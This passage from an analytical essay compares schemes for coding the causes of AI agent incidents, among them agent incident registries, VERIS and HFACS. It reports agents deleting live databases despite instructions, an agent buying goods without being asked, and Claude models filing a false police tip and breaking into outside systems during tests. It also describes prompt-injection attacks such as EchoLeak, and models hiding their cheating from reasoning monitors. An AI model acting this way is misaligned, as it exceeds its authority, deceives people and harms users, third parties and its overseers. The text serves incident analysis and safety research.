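The last column is less certain than it looks. A layer can contribute to a harm without being necessary for it, so better operations might not have prevented all of the 79 percent of incidents to which operations contributed. Two language models from different companies also often chose different secondary codes. But even if half of the secondary codes for operations were wrong, that layer would still have contributed to about 40 percent of incidents, compared with the 2 percent for which it was the primary code.

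The 84 percent for layer 1 doesn't measure how often agents make bad decisions on their own. Telukunta and colleagues include narrowly scoped credentials among the controls in that layer, so an incident gets the same primary code whether it came from giving the agent an administrator key or from the agent's own reckless choice. Many layer 1 incidents were also attacks in which somebody fed the agent malicious instructions.

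Other schemes leave the choice to the coder's judgement or to the sources. The MIT Entity field depends on how reports present the cause, so its counts are skewed towards whichever party journalists emphasise. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 publicly disclosed events involving agents, lists a "dominant" mechanism first and any others after it. As with CASE, a researcher who distrusts the ranking can ignore it and count every code.

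### Which incidents become public

Better coding, including recording several causes per incident, would not correct for incidents that never reach a database. Suppose journalists had reported every incident with an agent decision but only half of the others. The 100 invented records would then represent 130 incidents, and agent decisions would have contributed to 54 percent of them rather than the 70 percent in the records.

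Public records also don't include the number of agent runs. An agent that causes 10 incidents in a million tasks is much safer than one that causes 5 in ten thousand, but it would have twice as many entries in a database. Kumar and colleagues say this is why their registry cannot provide failure rates. They add that people seldom report controls that worked. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, voluntary reporting also introduces some sampling bias into its tracker.

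Readers can easily mistake an effect of selection for a finding about risk in the registry's figures on autonomy. Kumar and colleagues examined 336 records in which a generative AI system (one that produces text, code or other content) acted as an agent. They separated "realized" harm, where a real person or organisation suffered a consequence, from demonstrations that harm was possible. Realized harm occurred in 8 percent of the records for assistants, 8 percent for agents that needed approval, 24 percent for semi-autonomous agents and 54 percent for fully autonomous ones. The last figure is almost seven times the first, but because of selection, this doesn't establish that full autonomy makes harm almost seven times as likely.

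The registry also records how each event became public. Some records describe field events, which are attacks observed in real use or failures that happened without an attacker. The others come from researchers who reported a vulnerability or demonstrated an attack, usually before anyone was harmed. The next table sorts the published counts into these two groups.

| Autonomy | Field events, share of records | Realized harm in field events | Realized harm in reported flaws and demonstrations |
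|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7 of 83 (8%) | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| Needs approval | 2 of 25 (8%) | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Semi-autonomous | 52 of 169 (31%) | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 33 of 59 (56%) | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

The share of records with realized harm closely follows the share that describe field events, meaning events that happened in real use. Most records about assistants exist because a researcher found a flaw, while more than half of those about fully autonomous agents describe field events. At every level of autonomy, most field events involve harm, and the share with harm does not rise steadily as autonomy increases.

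Kumar and colleagues also calculated what the shares would be if every autonomy level had the same mix of disclosure types. Across the full registry, the adjusted shares were 42, 41, 34 and 45 percent, so the steep rise disappears. The figure for agents that need approval is especially uncertain because some disclosure types have only one or two records for those agents.

None of this shows that autonomy is safe. If autonomous agents do harm people more often, they would also produce more field events, and adjusting for the type of disclosure would remove part of a real effect. The coders also rated autonomy by how independently the agent acted in the event, whatever its maker advertised, so a rating may depend partly on whether somebody stopped the agent in time. The registry has no count of runs at each level of autonomy, so it can't be used to separate these explanations.

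The counts also depend on which sources supply the records. Leaving out a single security research site, which supplied many of the 336 records, raises the overall share with realized harm from 24 to 31 percent. Leaving out the ten largest sources raises it to 40 percent. Even with every cause in the registry coded correctly, the apparent risk from agents could be different if one prolific researcher had published less.

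### The case for naming one cause

Single-cause fields are practical because each incident counts once, the totals add up to 100 percent, and readers can follow a chart of the results from year to year. Naming one cause also gives somebody a clear task, whereas listing five may leave everyone waiting for someone else to act.

The first advantage is real but doesn't require naming a single cause. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether incident categories can be mutually exclusive and still cover everything without becoming too coarse to be informative. With three contributions they can, because the seven combinations in the invented database don't overlap and their counts add up to 100. Ten contributing factors would give 1,023 possible combinations, most of them empty. It would then be better to report how many incidents involved each factor, such as "60 of 100", and to warn readers not to add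 the figures together.

Double counting is a more serious problem when adding up money. An insurer that divides its losses by cause can't count a million-dollar loss three times, but it could split each loss equally among its causes. If all the invented incidents cost the same, configuration would get about 32 percent of the losses, agent decisions 39 percent and errors 29 percent. Ferguson and colleagues describe a more general method that averages a risk factor's share over every possible order of removing the factors. For the invented incidents, it gives the same result as an equal split. These percentages are useful for bookkeeping, but they don't measure how much each cause contributed to any one event.

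Single labels can still show trends, even if the rule for choosing them is biased, as long as the mix of combinations stays the same. If every row of the invented database doubled, every label's count would double too. But if the mix changes, the labels can hide real progress. Suppose that coders name errors first, then configuration, then agent decisions, and that software companies eliminate every plain error. The 50 incidents that needed an error no longer happen. The coders record 35 incidents under configuration and 15 under agent decisions both before and after the change, even though the incidents involving configuration have fallen from 60 to 35 and those involving agent decisions from 70 to 40.

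Better investigation can also create a false trend. Suppose coders put configuration first, and journalists begin to ask about permissions. They find that 10 of the 15 incidents previously blamed on the agent's decision alone also depended on overly broad access. The total for configuration correctly rises from 60 to 70, but the total for agent decisions falls from 25 to 15, even though agents behaved as before. If the database recorded every cause, configuration would still rise to 70, and agent decisions would stay at 70.

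The argument about clear tasks is strongest inside one organisation, where a manager can assign a repair to one team and call in others later. It is weaker for a public database. If a label named only one of the four companies involved in the PocketOS case, the other three would have a reason to do nothing. FMCSA coded one critical reason per crash, but wrote that doing so "merely begins the process" of explaining the crash.

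### When a single label does little damage

The size of the distortion depends on how many incidents have joint causes. If only 5 of the 100 had more than one cause, the choice of rule could change any cause's share by at most 5 percentage points. Joint causes may be about that rare for some kinds of incident. When a fraudster uses a working voice-cloning tool on a victim, for example, there may be no malfunction and no agent decision to record. A researcher can check how common joint causes are by coding every cause in a random sample before deciding whether to do the same for the rest of the database.

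A single label is also adequate when the rule for choosing it suits the question. A developer deciding where to start repairing an agent can reasonably look for the earliest decisive error, as long as nobody later cites the results as the share of accidents that agents cause. Labeling each incident by its main cause does little harm if the database also records the other causes, as CASE does, and states how it chooses the main one, because readers can then recalculate the totals.

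## Schemes that record several causes

Researchers who want to record several causes for one agent incident can borrow from aviation and computer security, where investigators have done this for years.

### Precedents in aviation and computer security

*The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (Shappell and Weigmann, 2000) reports that human error plays a part in 70 to 80 percent of civil and military aviation accidents. Shappell and Weigmann argued that most accident databases were not based on any theory of human error, which made it hard for analysts to work out how to prevent further accidents.

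Their system, HFACS, sorts causes into four levels: unsafe acts, preconditions for unsafe acts, unsafe supervision and organisational influences. Suppose a pilot skips a checklist item (an unsafe act) because he is tired (a precondition), on a flight his supervisor should not have given him (unsafe supervision), at an airline that employs too few crew (an organisational influence). An investigator can record all four causes, whereas a last-failure rule would record only the pilot's act. HFACS builds on the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which an accident happens when the holes in several layers of defence line up. US Defense Department investigators have used HFACS since 2011. Sluss writes in *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System 8.0* that it concentrates on flaws in the safety management system instead of individual failure.

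The security scheme, VERIS (the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing), is more relevant to AI agents because it covers credentials, misconfigured software and deleted data. The telecoms company Verizon uses it for a yearly report on data breaches. Coders describe who acted, what they did, which assets they affected and how. They sort the actions into seven categories: malware, hacking, social tactics, misuse, physical actions, error and environmental events. According to VERIS's *Threat Actions*, most incidents involve several actions, often from more than one category. A simplified version for beginners has a separate yes-or-no question for each category, so coders can record both error and misuse in the same incident.

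For a single act, however, the coder usually has to choose between error and misuse based on intent. VERIS's *Topic Specific Guidance* gives the example of an employee who sends confidential documents to the wrong person, which is an error if it was accidental and misuse if it was deliberate. Misuse in VERIS means using entrusted resources or privileges in a way they weren't intended to be used, and it doesn't require malice. An employee who breaks company policy by emailing work documents to a personal account to finish them at home has committed misuse, with "convenience" as the motive.

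The hosting company's missing check in the shop owner's case is a programming error, which VERIS gives as an example of error. The administrator key is harder to classify if the owner granted it deliberately, because VERIS excludes from error anything done "intentionally or by default that later proves to be unwise". Granting the key isn't clearly misuse either, because the owner was entitled to give it out. The OECD's reporting framework has a similar gap.

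VERIS also has no actor category for the agent. Its list of actors covers outsiders, insiders and business partners. According to Verizon's *VERIS Actors*, the company's team decided in 2024 against adding a category it jokingly called "Evil AGI". A coder who kept to the list would have to attribute the deletion to the owner or record the actor as unknown. VERIS doesn't record the order of events either, although its maintainers have considered adding this in version 2.0.

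### System, contextual and cognitive factors

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) applies the idea of a chain of causes to agents, citing HFACS as a model. It divides the possible causes into three groups.

| Group | What it covers |
|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompt, scaffolding |
| Contextual factors | Definition of the task, tools, information |
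| Cognitive errors | Failures of observation, understanding, decision-making or carrying out an action |

System factors stay the same wherever people use the agent. They include the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools). Contextual factors depend on the job and setting. Cognitive errors arise from the other two groups and lead most directly to the harm. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" for observable flaws in an agent's behaviour, without assuming that it thinks as a person does.

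Their main example is a prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read. An agent visits a web page, follows the hidden text and sends its user's private information to a stranger. The system factor could be scaffolding that fails to filter out such instructions, and the contextual factor is the malicious page. The developer can improve the filter, and whoever runs the agent can block sites known to contain such text, without anyone first deciding which factor is the main cause.

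Ezell and colleagues also apply the framework to EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. The team could suggest factors in all three groups from public information, but could not tell whether Copilot had failed to recognise the instructions as malicious or had recognised them and complied anyway. A developer would probably repair these two faults differently. The factors are therefore hypotheses, which investigators test with activity logs, system documentation and details of the system's tools.

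The groups overlap in places. For example, an agent's reward function, which scores its behaviour during training, is part of the system but also expresses the goal of a task. Ezell and colleagues advise analysts to use whichever category best helps them find a remedy. This is sensible for investigating a single incident but less suitable for a database, where the totals would depend on which remedy each analyst had in mind.

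The framework can represent all three contributions to a jointly caused harm. An agent decision would usually be recorded as a cognitive error. An error in the scaffolding is a system factor, and an error in someone else's software can be recorded as a tool that doesn't work as expected. The paper's main discussion of tools covers configuration under "excessive tool access", meaning more access than the task requires. But the fuller list of factors, which a coder would probably use as a checklist, omits excessive access, although it includes tools that an agent cannot reach.

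The framework also omits approval steps and backups, and it has no equivalent of HFACS's levels for supervision and organisational influences at the company using the agent. If a manager told staff to let agents run unattended, an investigator would have to add a factor to record it. Ezell and colleagues expect such additions. They acknowledge that their list is incomplete, that industries may need their own factors, and that research on how agents process information is not yet advanced enough to support detailed categories of cognitive error.

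### The Agent Incident Registry

The Agent Incident Registry is designed more for counting and comparing events than for investigating them. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and other incident databases, and found 602 candidates. After merging duplicates, they had 487 records, each with a source and a quotation from it. Four fields separate questions that other databases often combine.

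| Field | What it records | Values (number of records) |
|---|---|---|
| Causal role | Who or what acted | Agent acted (380); AI was the target (69); person acted on AI output (36); source only drew out a response (2) |
| Disclosure class | How the event came to light | Attack or attempt observed in use (110); safety failure with no adversary (92); reported vulnerability (199); research demonstration (86) |
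| Trigger | What set the event off | Eight families, including prompt injection, misuse and autonomous action with no adversary |
| Realized harm | Whether a real party suffered a consequence | Yes (184); no (303) |

Kumar and colleagues count Replit's deletion of a live database as realized harm but EchoLeak as a demonstration, because nobody documented that EchoLeak harmed a customer. In a database with only one list of "incidents", the two would count equally.

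The separate fields also make accidents easy to find. The 92 safety failures are events where no attacker supplied the trigger. The agent acted in 82 of them, and 87 of the 92 involved realized harm. That share is high partly because accidents that hurt nobody seldom become public.

Records of these accidents can help in planning safety tests. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents, in each of which an attacker has planted an instruction in something the agent reads. An agent could pass them all and still delete a live database during an ordinary repair. To test for that, Kumar and colleagues suggest varying an agent's workload, permissions and means of recovery without any malicious input. A field that offered only "AI" or "human" as the cause could not have revealed this gap, because its "AI" total would include both successful attacks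 and accidents.

The causal role field still allows only one answer per record. Kumar and colleagues flag the records whose role is debatable, which are 113 of the 487, or almost a quarter. To test their effect, they recalculate how many of the records where the agent acted involved realized harm. The share is 33 percent (124 of 380) as coded and 32 percent without the flagged records.

They also calculate the lowest and highest shares that the disputed labels allow. For the lowest, they count a disputed record as an agent's action only if it involved no realized harm, and for the highest, only if it involved realized harm. The share ranges from 27 to 42 percent. Anyone who cites the 33 percent should give this range too, though it reflects only disagreement about roles and doesn't account for which events become public.

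None of the four causal roles describes a user's configuration. The shop owner's case would count as "agent acted", with or without the administrator key. "Person acted on AI output" wouldn't fit, because it covers someone who follows an agent's advice, and the owner acted before the agent did. Other registry fields, such as the one for safeguards present, could record some of this information, but the field for tool access is "unknown" in all 487 records.

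The codes for mechanisms are more flexible because a record can have several. Kumar and colleagues take them from a list of ten risks for agents by OWASP, which publishes guidance on software security. Of the 451 records to which the list applies, 350 have several codes. One code covers an agent that uses a legitimate tool unsafely within its granted privileges, and another covers the abuse of credentials or inherited privileges, so the codes can show that access played a part in an incident. However, fixed rules assigned some of the codes, partly from the registry's other labels, and Kumar and colleagues warn against treating the totals as measures of how common each mechanism is.

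The registry's website belongs to Enkrypt AI, an agent-security firm that Anaconda acquired in August 2026 (Anaconda, 2026). Kumar and colleagues work for Anaconda, and they disclose that it sells agent-security products and that this conflict of interest is relevant to how they collected and coded events. A company that sells such products benefits if agents look dangerous. Outsiders can check individual records against the quotations and sources, but the independent process for correcting records was not yet running when the data were frozen in September 2026.

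### Twelve kinds of interaction failure

Wang and colleagues study what went wrong between an agent and the people who used or encountered it. They began with 3,754 records from AIAAIC and the AIID. They looked for agents by searching for known products, "agentic" tags and titles containing "agent" or "bot". They then read the sources and removed cases that had no real agent, no actual harm, or harm that did not arise in an interaction with people, which left 695 incidents.

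Wang and colleagues checked a random 280 of the 2,775 records that the search had left out and found 23 that belonged in the collection. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents in total. All 23 fitted the existing categories, so the omissions affect the counts more than the list of categories.

To develop that list, two of the researchers described in their own words what had failed in 200 randomly chosen incidents. They grouped similar descriptions, then revised and retested the groups more than sixteen times. They ended up with 12 failure modes across three stages: during the interaction, after something has gone wrong, and over time. Coders gave each incident every mode that its sources supported. The 695 incidents have 1,142 labels, or about 1.6 each.

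The coders also rated autonomy as low if a person took part in each of the agent's contributions, and high if the agent took the lead. Five of the modes are especially relevant to jointly caused harm.

| Failure mode | Meaning | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary violation | The agent went beyond what the user thought they had delegated | 170 | 91 |
| Insufficient control | The user could not easily pause, redirect or constrain the agent | 45 | 36 |
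| Overextension of delegated authority | Permission given for one purpose spread to others | 16 | 28 |
| No timely intervention | People could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it | 6 | 54 |
| No effective repair | The people affected could not undo or correct the result | 22 | 20 |

A boundary violation at high autonomy usually involves an agent decision. In one case, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31 with his card. Insufficient control often comes from the configuration. Wang and colleagues use Replit's code freeze as an example and argue that a ban typed into a prompt is just another request and doesn't block the action. Overextension concerns permissions that outlast their purpose. Microsoft Copilot, for example, could still return content from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners made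 them private.

An incident can have several of these modes, so a coder can record both that an agent exceeded its task and that an old permission made this possible. However, the modes describe what people could not see, stop or undo, which is not quite the same as a cause. For example, a user may have had no stop button, but the incident may have ended too quickly for one to help. Plain errors have no mode of their own. The closest is "failure goes undetected", which Wang and colleagues apply to a coding agent that wrote an access check backwards, so that it let in the people it should have blocked. The flaw reached more than 170 applications. The label records that nobody caught the mistake, but not whether a person, a model or other software made it.

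Wang and colleagues mainly argue that an agent's configuration shapes how it fails, so the same model can fail differently on the same task. They use "configuration" mainly to mean how much the agent does between points of human involvement, whether a person is involved before the consequential step, and whether anyone can reverse the result. They point out that Operator would have returned a list of eggs if it had only been able to report what it found.

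They conclude that such failures may persist even with a better model or an approval step. The step can be missing for the one operation that matters, people can get used to approving everything, or the agent can inherit the authority of the person who was supposed to check it.

The egg example is convincing, because an agent that cannot pay cannot buy anything. But no two incidents in the collection show the same model doing the same task under different configurations. The low-autonomy cases include chatbots and smart speakers, while many of the high-autonomy ones involve coding agents, so the products differ as well as the settings. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they are partly comparing older systems with newer ones, since the incidents span 2016 to 2026 and most of the high-autonomy ones are recent. They propose tests that would vary only the configuration and keep the model and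 task fixed, which would give much stronger evidence of how large the effect is.

All 12 modes occurred at both levels of autonomy, which Wang and colleagues take to suggest that more autonomous agents don't need a new taxonomy. They concede that this result partly reflects how they built the list, from a collection in which 65 percent of incidents had low autonomy. They also note that two levels are a coarse measure. A user who approves a plan in advance and one who only reads a summary afterwards are both in the high-autonomy group, although only the first could have prevented the harm.

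The definition of an agent is also broad. It includes companion chatbots and Tesla's Autopilot, so the 695 incidents are not limited to agents that run commands or make payments. Like other collections based on public reports, this one probably overrepresents severe cases, consumer products and stories from the English-language press.

### Coding the PocketOS incident three ways

The loss of PocketOS's database is a useful test of the three schemes because all three kinds of cause probably contributed. A news article in the AI Incident Database's *Report 7311* (2026) adds that the agent had encountered mismatched credentials before it deleted the storage volume. According to Wang and colleagues, the token had been issued for managing internet domains but "silently" allowed the destruction of production data. If so, PocketOS may not have known how much access it was granting, which would make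 the token's scope look more like an error or a design fault than a deliberate choice.

The next table applies each scheme's published definitions to the case. Only one code in it, "no timely intervention", comes directly from a scheme's own researchers, Wang and colleagues, who illustrate it with PocketOS.

| What contributed | Ezell and colleagues | Kumar and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
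| Broad token | Contextual factor: excessive tool access | Perhaps the code for abuse of privileges; no causal role | Overextension of delegated authority |
| Agent chose to delete the volume | Cognitive error: understanding or decision-making | Agent acted; trigger was autonomous action with no adversary | Boundary violation |
| Probable missing check at Railway | Contextual factor: tool did not work as expected | No clear code | Partly covered by no timely intervention |
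| Backups disappeared with the volume | No listed factor | No usable field | Perhaps no effective repair |

Ezell and colleagues' framework records the most information about causes. Unlike the other two, it also raises the question of whether the agent's error was one of understanding or decision-making. It was an error of understanding if the agent wrongly assumed that the volume belonged only to the test environment, and of decision-making if the agent knew that the volume held live data. Clearer labels on the volumes might prevent the first error but not the second. An investigator would want the full log, because the agent's written "confession" can't establish which error it made. The framework leaves out the backups and doesn't show which of the four companies could have changed each factor.

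The registry's fields most clearly record the simple facts that the agent acted, there was no attacker, and the harm was real. The autonomy level would probably be "semi-autonomous", which Kumar and colleagues gave Replit's agent because it ran consequential commands without approval while working on a task assigned by a user. But these values would be the same for both incidents, so like the AIID's codes, they don't show that different parties controlled the configuration.

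The OWASP codes could separate the two cases, but choosing between the codes would be difficult. The code for unsafe use of a tool requires the agent to have stayed within its granted privileges, while the code for "rogue agents" covers harmful behaviour outside its authorised scope. PocketOS's agent arguably did both, because the token allowed the deletion but nobody had authorised it for the task. Since a record can have several codes, the coder could include both and explain why.

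Wang and colleagues' modes best describe the position of PocketOS's founder, who could not have intervened in the nine seconds that the deletion took. The modes also cover the recovery, although "no effective repair" is debatable because Railway, the hosting company, eventually helped restore the data. They mostly omit Railway's part in the loss. "No timely intervention" records that nobody had a chance to stop the command, but not that Railway's software might have provided that chance.

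All three schemes record more than the explanation in the OECD monitor, which attributes the loss to the agent's autonomous decision, but each omits something different. An analyst could fill most of the gaps in any of the schemes by also recording who controlled each contributing factor and whether a usable backup existed.

### Responsibility and cost

When a record lists several causes, connecting each one to the party that controlled it makes it harder for companies to blame one another, because readers can see what each company failed to do. One objection to listing several causes is that it dilutes responsibility. If the PocketOS record named the customer, the coding tool, the model and the hosting company, each of the companies behind them could blame the other three. A list of causes without names would make this easy.

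Verizon's researchers set a good model in VERIS by recording an incident with two victims as two linked entries, each with its own victim, actions and remedies. Spitler (2017), in *This framework ain't big enough for the both of us*, describes a dental office whose computer was infected with malware. Thieves stole the office's banking password and used it to transfer $51,201 to Romania. The dentist needed protection against malware, and the bank needed a second check on logins. A single record could lead researchers to recommend the bank's remedy to dentists.

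Records of agent incidents could do something similar. A record of the PocketOS incident would list tokens with narrower permissions and a confirmation step under Railway, separate backups under PocketOS, and a pause before destructive commands under the maker of the coding tool. None of these companies could reasonably use that record as an excuse to do nothing.

The objection is stronger when one party meant to do harm. In the espionage campaign that used Claude Code, a plain list of causes could put the attackers on the same level as a developer whose safeguards were too weak. VERIS partly avoids this by recording actors separately from actions. Under VERIS's *Threat Actors* (2014), an employee who accidentally leaves an application open to attack does not count as a threat actor if someone else then breaks in. A scheme for agents could record each party's intent separately, which would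 keep the attackers' intent visible without hiding the other causes.

Vendors could also abuse a configuration code. Someone always gives an agent its access, so a careless coder could tick "configuration" for every incident, and a vendor could then cite the total as proof that users are to blame. Coders can limit this by applying the but-for test to configuration too, and by recording who chose the setting, since at Replit it was mostly the vendor.

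The other common objection is the amount of work involved. Security analysts have shown that people can apply several labels per incident on a large scale. Verizon analysed more than 10,000 breaches for its 2024 report, though it called this "an enormous amount of work" and had many outside contributors. The collections of AI agent incidents are still much smaller. Two researchers coded Wang and colleagues' 695 incidents, and the registry relied on one curator and one reviewer for its 487 records. Human coders could not easily keep up with the OECD monitor, but its language model could fill in several fields as easily as one.

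Language models can also reduce the work involved in longer investigations. In *9 seconds*, the Substack writer mhsu2112 used Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5 to produce a prototype accident report on PocketOS, in the style of the US agency that investigates plane crashes. The models worked from technical documentation and posts by PocketOS's founder and Railway. A draft like this could give a human investigator a list of possible causes to check, though one prototype doesn't establish how reliable such reports would be. mhsu2112 would prefer an independent body with the authority to question the companies.

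Most of the burden of recording several causes comes from keeping the evidence, not from the number of labels. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep complete logs of an agent's inputs and outputs, which takes storage space and can expose private information. To limit these problems, they suggest putting only redacted details in ordinary reports and giving investigators the full logs when a case merits it.

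A database could divide its work in the same way and save the long list of factors for severe or puzzling cases. For every other agent incident, an editor could record whether configuration, an agent decision and a plain error were each necessary for the harm (yes, no or unknown), and who controlled each one. Annotators needed only a few minutes per incident to apply GMF, the AIID's taxonomy of technical failures, once suitable labels existed, so these three questions should add little work for an editor who has just read the articles.

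## What coders can know, and how far they agree

An editor can ask whether configuration, an agent decision and a plain error were each necessary for a harm, but for many incidents the answer to at least one of these questions is unknown. A newspaper might report that an agent deleted the shop owner's database but not say what her credential allowed, because the reporter didn't ask or the owner didn't know. A new permissions field would stay empty for that incident until someone who knew the facts disclosed them.

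### The facts that separate the three contributions

Ezell and colleagues list the information that investigators of agent incidents need. The next table adapts their list to the three contributions and adds approval settings and the people who could have stopped the action, because a coder can't judge the configuration without them.

| Fact | What it helps to settle | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
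| Prompts from the developer and the user | Whether anyone requested or forbade the action | Developer, user |
| Permissions, and how the agent got them | Whether narrower access would have blocked the action | User, deployer, maker of the tool |
| Log of actions, with times | Whether the agent or a person chose the action | Developer, deployer |
| Approval settings | Whether anyone had to approve the action, and whether they saw a request | Deployer |
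| Tool documentation and error messages | Whether the tool worked as described or lacked a check | Maker of the tool |
| State of the data before and after, including backups | How much was lost and whether anyone could restore it | Hosting company, user |
| Who could have stopped the action, and how quickly | Whether supervision was a real safeguard | Deployer |

These facts are usually spread among several parties. In the shop owner's case, the agent's developer would have the prompts and the log, the owner would know which settings she chose, and only the hosting company could find the missing check in its software. A journalist who spoke to only one of them would learn about one or two of the three causes. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers ask users to share diagnostic information voluntarily, as many software companies already do.

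How the agent got its access matters especially. Ezell and colleagues distinguish credentials supplied by the user, credentials supplied by the developer, and accounts the agent created itself. The shop owner gave her agent the administrator key, so the access was part of her configuration. If the agent had found the key in an old file and used it without asking, its access would have been partly its own decision. A news story might describe both cases as an agent "with administrator access".

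Even a complete log can leave gaps. For example, Ezell and colleagues note that a browser agent's log may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a website's data policy in an earlier session. Companies also delete logs. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also had agreements with some approved customers to store nothing by default. Unless someone requests a log early, it may no longer exist when an investigator needs it.

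### How much is missing

The Agent Incident Registry measures missing information most clearly, because its designers included fields for safeguards and tool access and marked them "unknown" when the sources gave no information. Kumar and colleagues could not establish what happened to any safeguards in 390 of the 487 records, or 80 percent. The extent of the agent's tool access is unknown in all 487. Information about the agent's authority and whether anyone could reverse its actions was also too sparse to analyse.

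Marking these gaps as "unknown" avoids the common mistake of entering "no" whenever an article doesn't mention permissions, which would make configuration look rarer than it is, especially for the shortest articles. Leaving out the unknown records is also a problem, because the 97 records with a known outcome for safeguards are probably not typical. Reporters are more likely to mention a safeguard if it failed in a striking way, so Kumar and colleagues don't use this field to estimate how well safeguards work.

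Wang and colleagues found similar gaps in the two older databases. Neither AIAAIC nor the AIID records how autonomously an agent was running, how many actions it took after the last human input, whether there was a checkpoint, or whether anyone could undo the result. CSET's annotators assigned an autonomy level to some AIID incidents but stopped in 2024. Wang and colleagues had to infer autonomy from the linked news reports, and they used only two levels because the reports seldom described approval requirements or background activity consistently enough for a finer scale.

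Sometimes the reports don't even establish the harm. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) coded 1,331 incidents involving children, most of them from the OECD monitor. For 112 of these, the available reporting did not support any category on one of the study's two lists of harms. Causes are usually harder to establish than harms, because a victim can describe an injury without knowing anything about the system involved.

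### What a developer's logs can add

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes what the company's Claude models did on real websites during tests and internal work. In some cases, Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. In the best-known case, it sent the police a false tip about a murder.

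On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was running a test in which it had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page described an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and had a form for tips. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page did not describe the perpetrator. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

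Journalists had nothing to report until Anthropic examined its logs. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), neither the company nor the police knew about the tip until Anthropic found it on 28 September, 72 days after the event. If a member of the public had noticed the message earlier, it would have looked like a hoax written by a person, and an incident database might never have included it.

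The logs and test instructions provide evidence about all three contributions. The configuration gave the model access to live websites and let it choose its own tasks. The agent decided to submit the form and invent a sighting, since no person chose either. According to the account that Bot Mutiny quotes, Anthropic had barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying anything or making destructive submissions, but the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". That gap may have been an error, or it may have been deliberate, because many forms are harmless and a test that banned them all would cover less of what agents do. Anthropic's public account doesn't settle this, so a careful coder would enter "yes" for configuration, "yes" for the agent's decision and "unknown" for error.

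A second set of incidents can be compared directly with a news-based record. During cybersecurity tests in 2026, Claude models broke into the real systems of outside organisations. In OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), the explanation gives the cause as "malfunction (due to misconfiguration of test environments)", and the summary lists three organisations between April and July.

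Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers more of the causes. The instructions described the setting as a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was mistakenly connected to the open internet. The models also ran without the cyberattack safeguards that Anthropic builds into its released products. This is standard for such tests, so it was deliberate. The agents then chose their own steps in attacking real systems, and Anthropic calls these actions "misaligned". It also reports that in some cases the models tried to stop the task.

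The number of incidents also changed, from three to four. Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which are full records of a model's inputs and outputs. That search missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic found this set in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and it contained the fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

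Inside information can also show whether the same condition was an error or a choice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, and these affected real people and organisations. Here too the model could reach the internet, but the institute had enabled access deliberately, as it normally did at the time, whereas in Anthropic's tests access was an error. An error of this kind calls for a technical check that the network is closed, while the institute's choice calls for a decision about whether such tests should be connected at all.

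Anthropic sells Claude, so it has an interest in how people understand these events, and it chose which cases to describe and how much detail to give. It left out the names of the affected organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so outsiders can't easily check its account with them. Anthropic also made its own judgment that the October cases had "minimal real-world impact". The Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" and pointed out that such cases involve real victims and grieving families.

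Some of Anthropic's findings are more credible because they are unflattering. It called its models' actions misaligned instead of blaming only the test set-up, and it disclosed that its first search had missed an incident. It also released one transcript and published its assessment of the UK tests alongside an independent report. Anthropic still has a conflict of interest, however, and it used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged. A weakness in Claude's judgment could therefore have affected both the models' actions and the search for them.

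A news-based database has the same problem. Most articles about the false tip relied on Anthropic's report, so an editor who read five of them would still be relying on one company's account. Editors should record the source of each causal fact and whether anyone outside the company had access to the logs.

### Why an agent's confession is weak evidence

Coders can use logs to establish what an agent did, but its reasons are harder to determine. After deleting Jason Lemkin's data, Replit's agent wrote, "I deleted the entire database without permission". The agent that deleted PocketOS's data wrote, "I violated every principle I was given". Both statements read like confessions, and newspapers quoted them widely.

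When a user asks an agent to explain a deletion, the underlying language model writes the reply from the earlier commands, the rules it received and the user's question, which may be an accusation. A stranger with the same log could write an equally convincing confession. The reply may accurately describe the deletion and the broken rule, but the log already contains those facts. Only the agent could supply its reason for the deletion, and nobody can check whether the reason it gives is true.

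Reasoning that a model writes before it acts is better evidence than an explanation it gives after being accused, because the earlier reasoning can't be a response to the accusation. Ezell and colleagues mention OpenAI models that wrote about cheating on a task before doing it, but warn that written reasoning does not always match the process that produces an action. Training can make the mismatch worse, since a model penalized for writing about cheating may learn to cheat without mentioning it.

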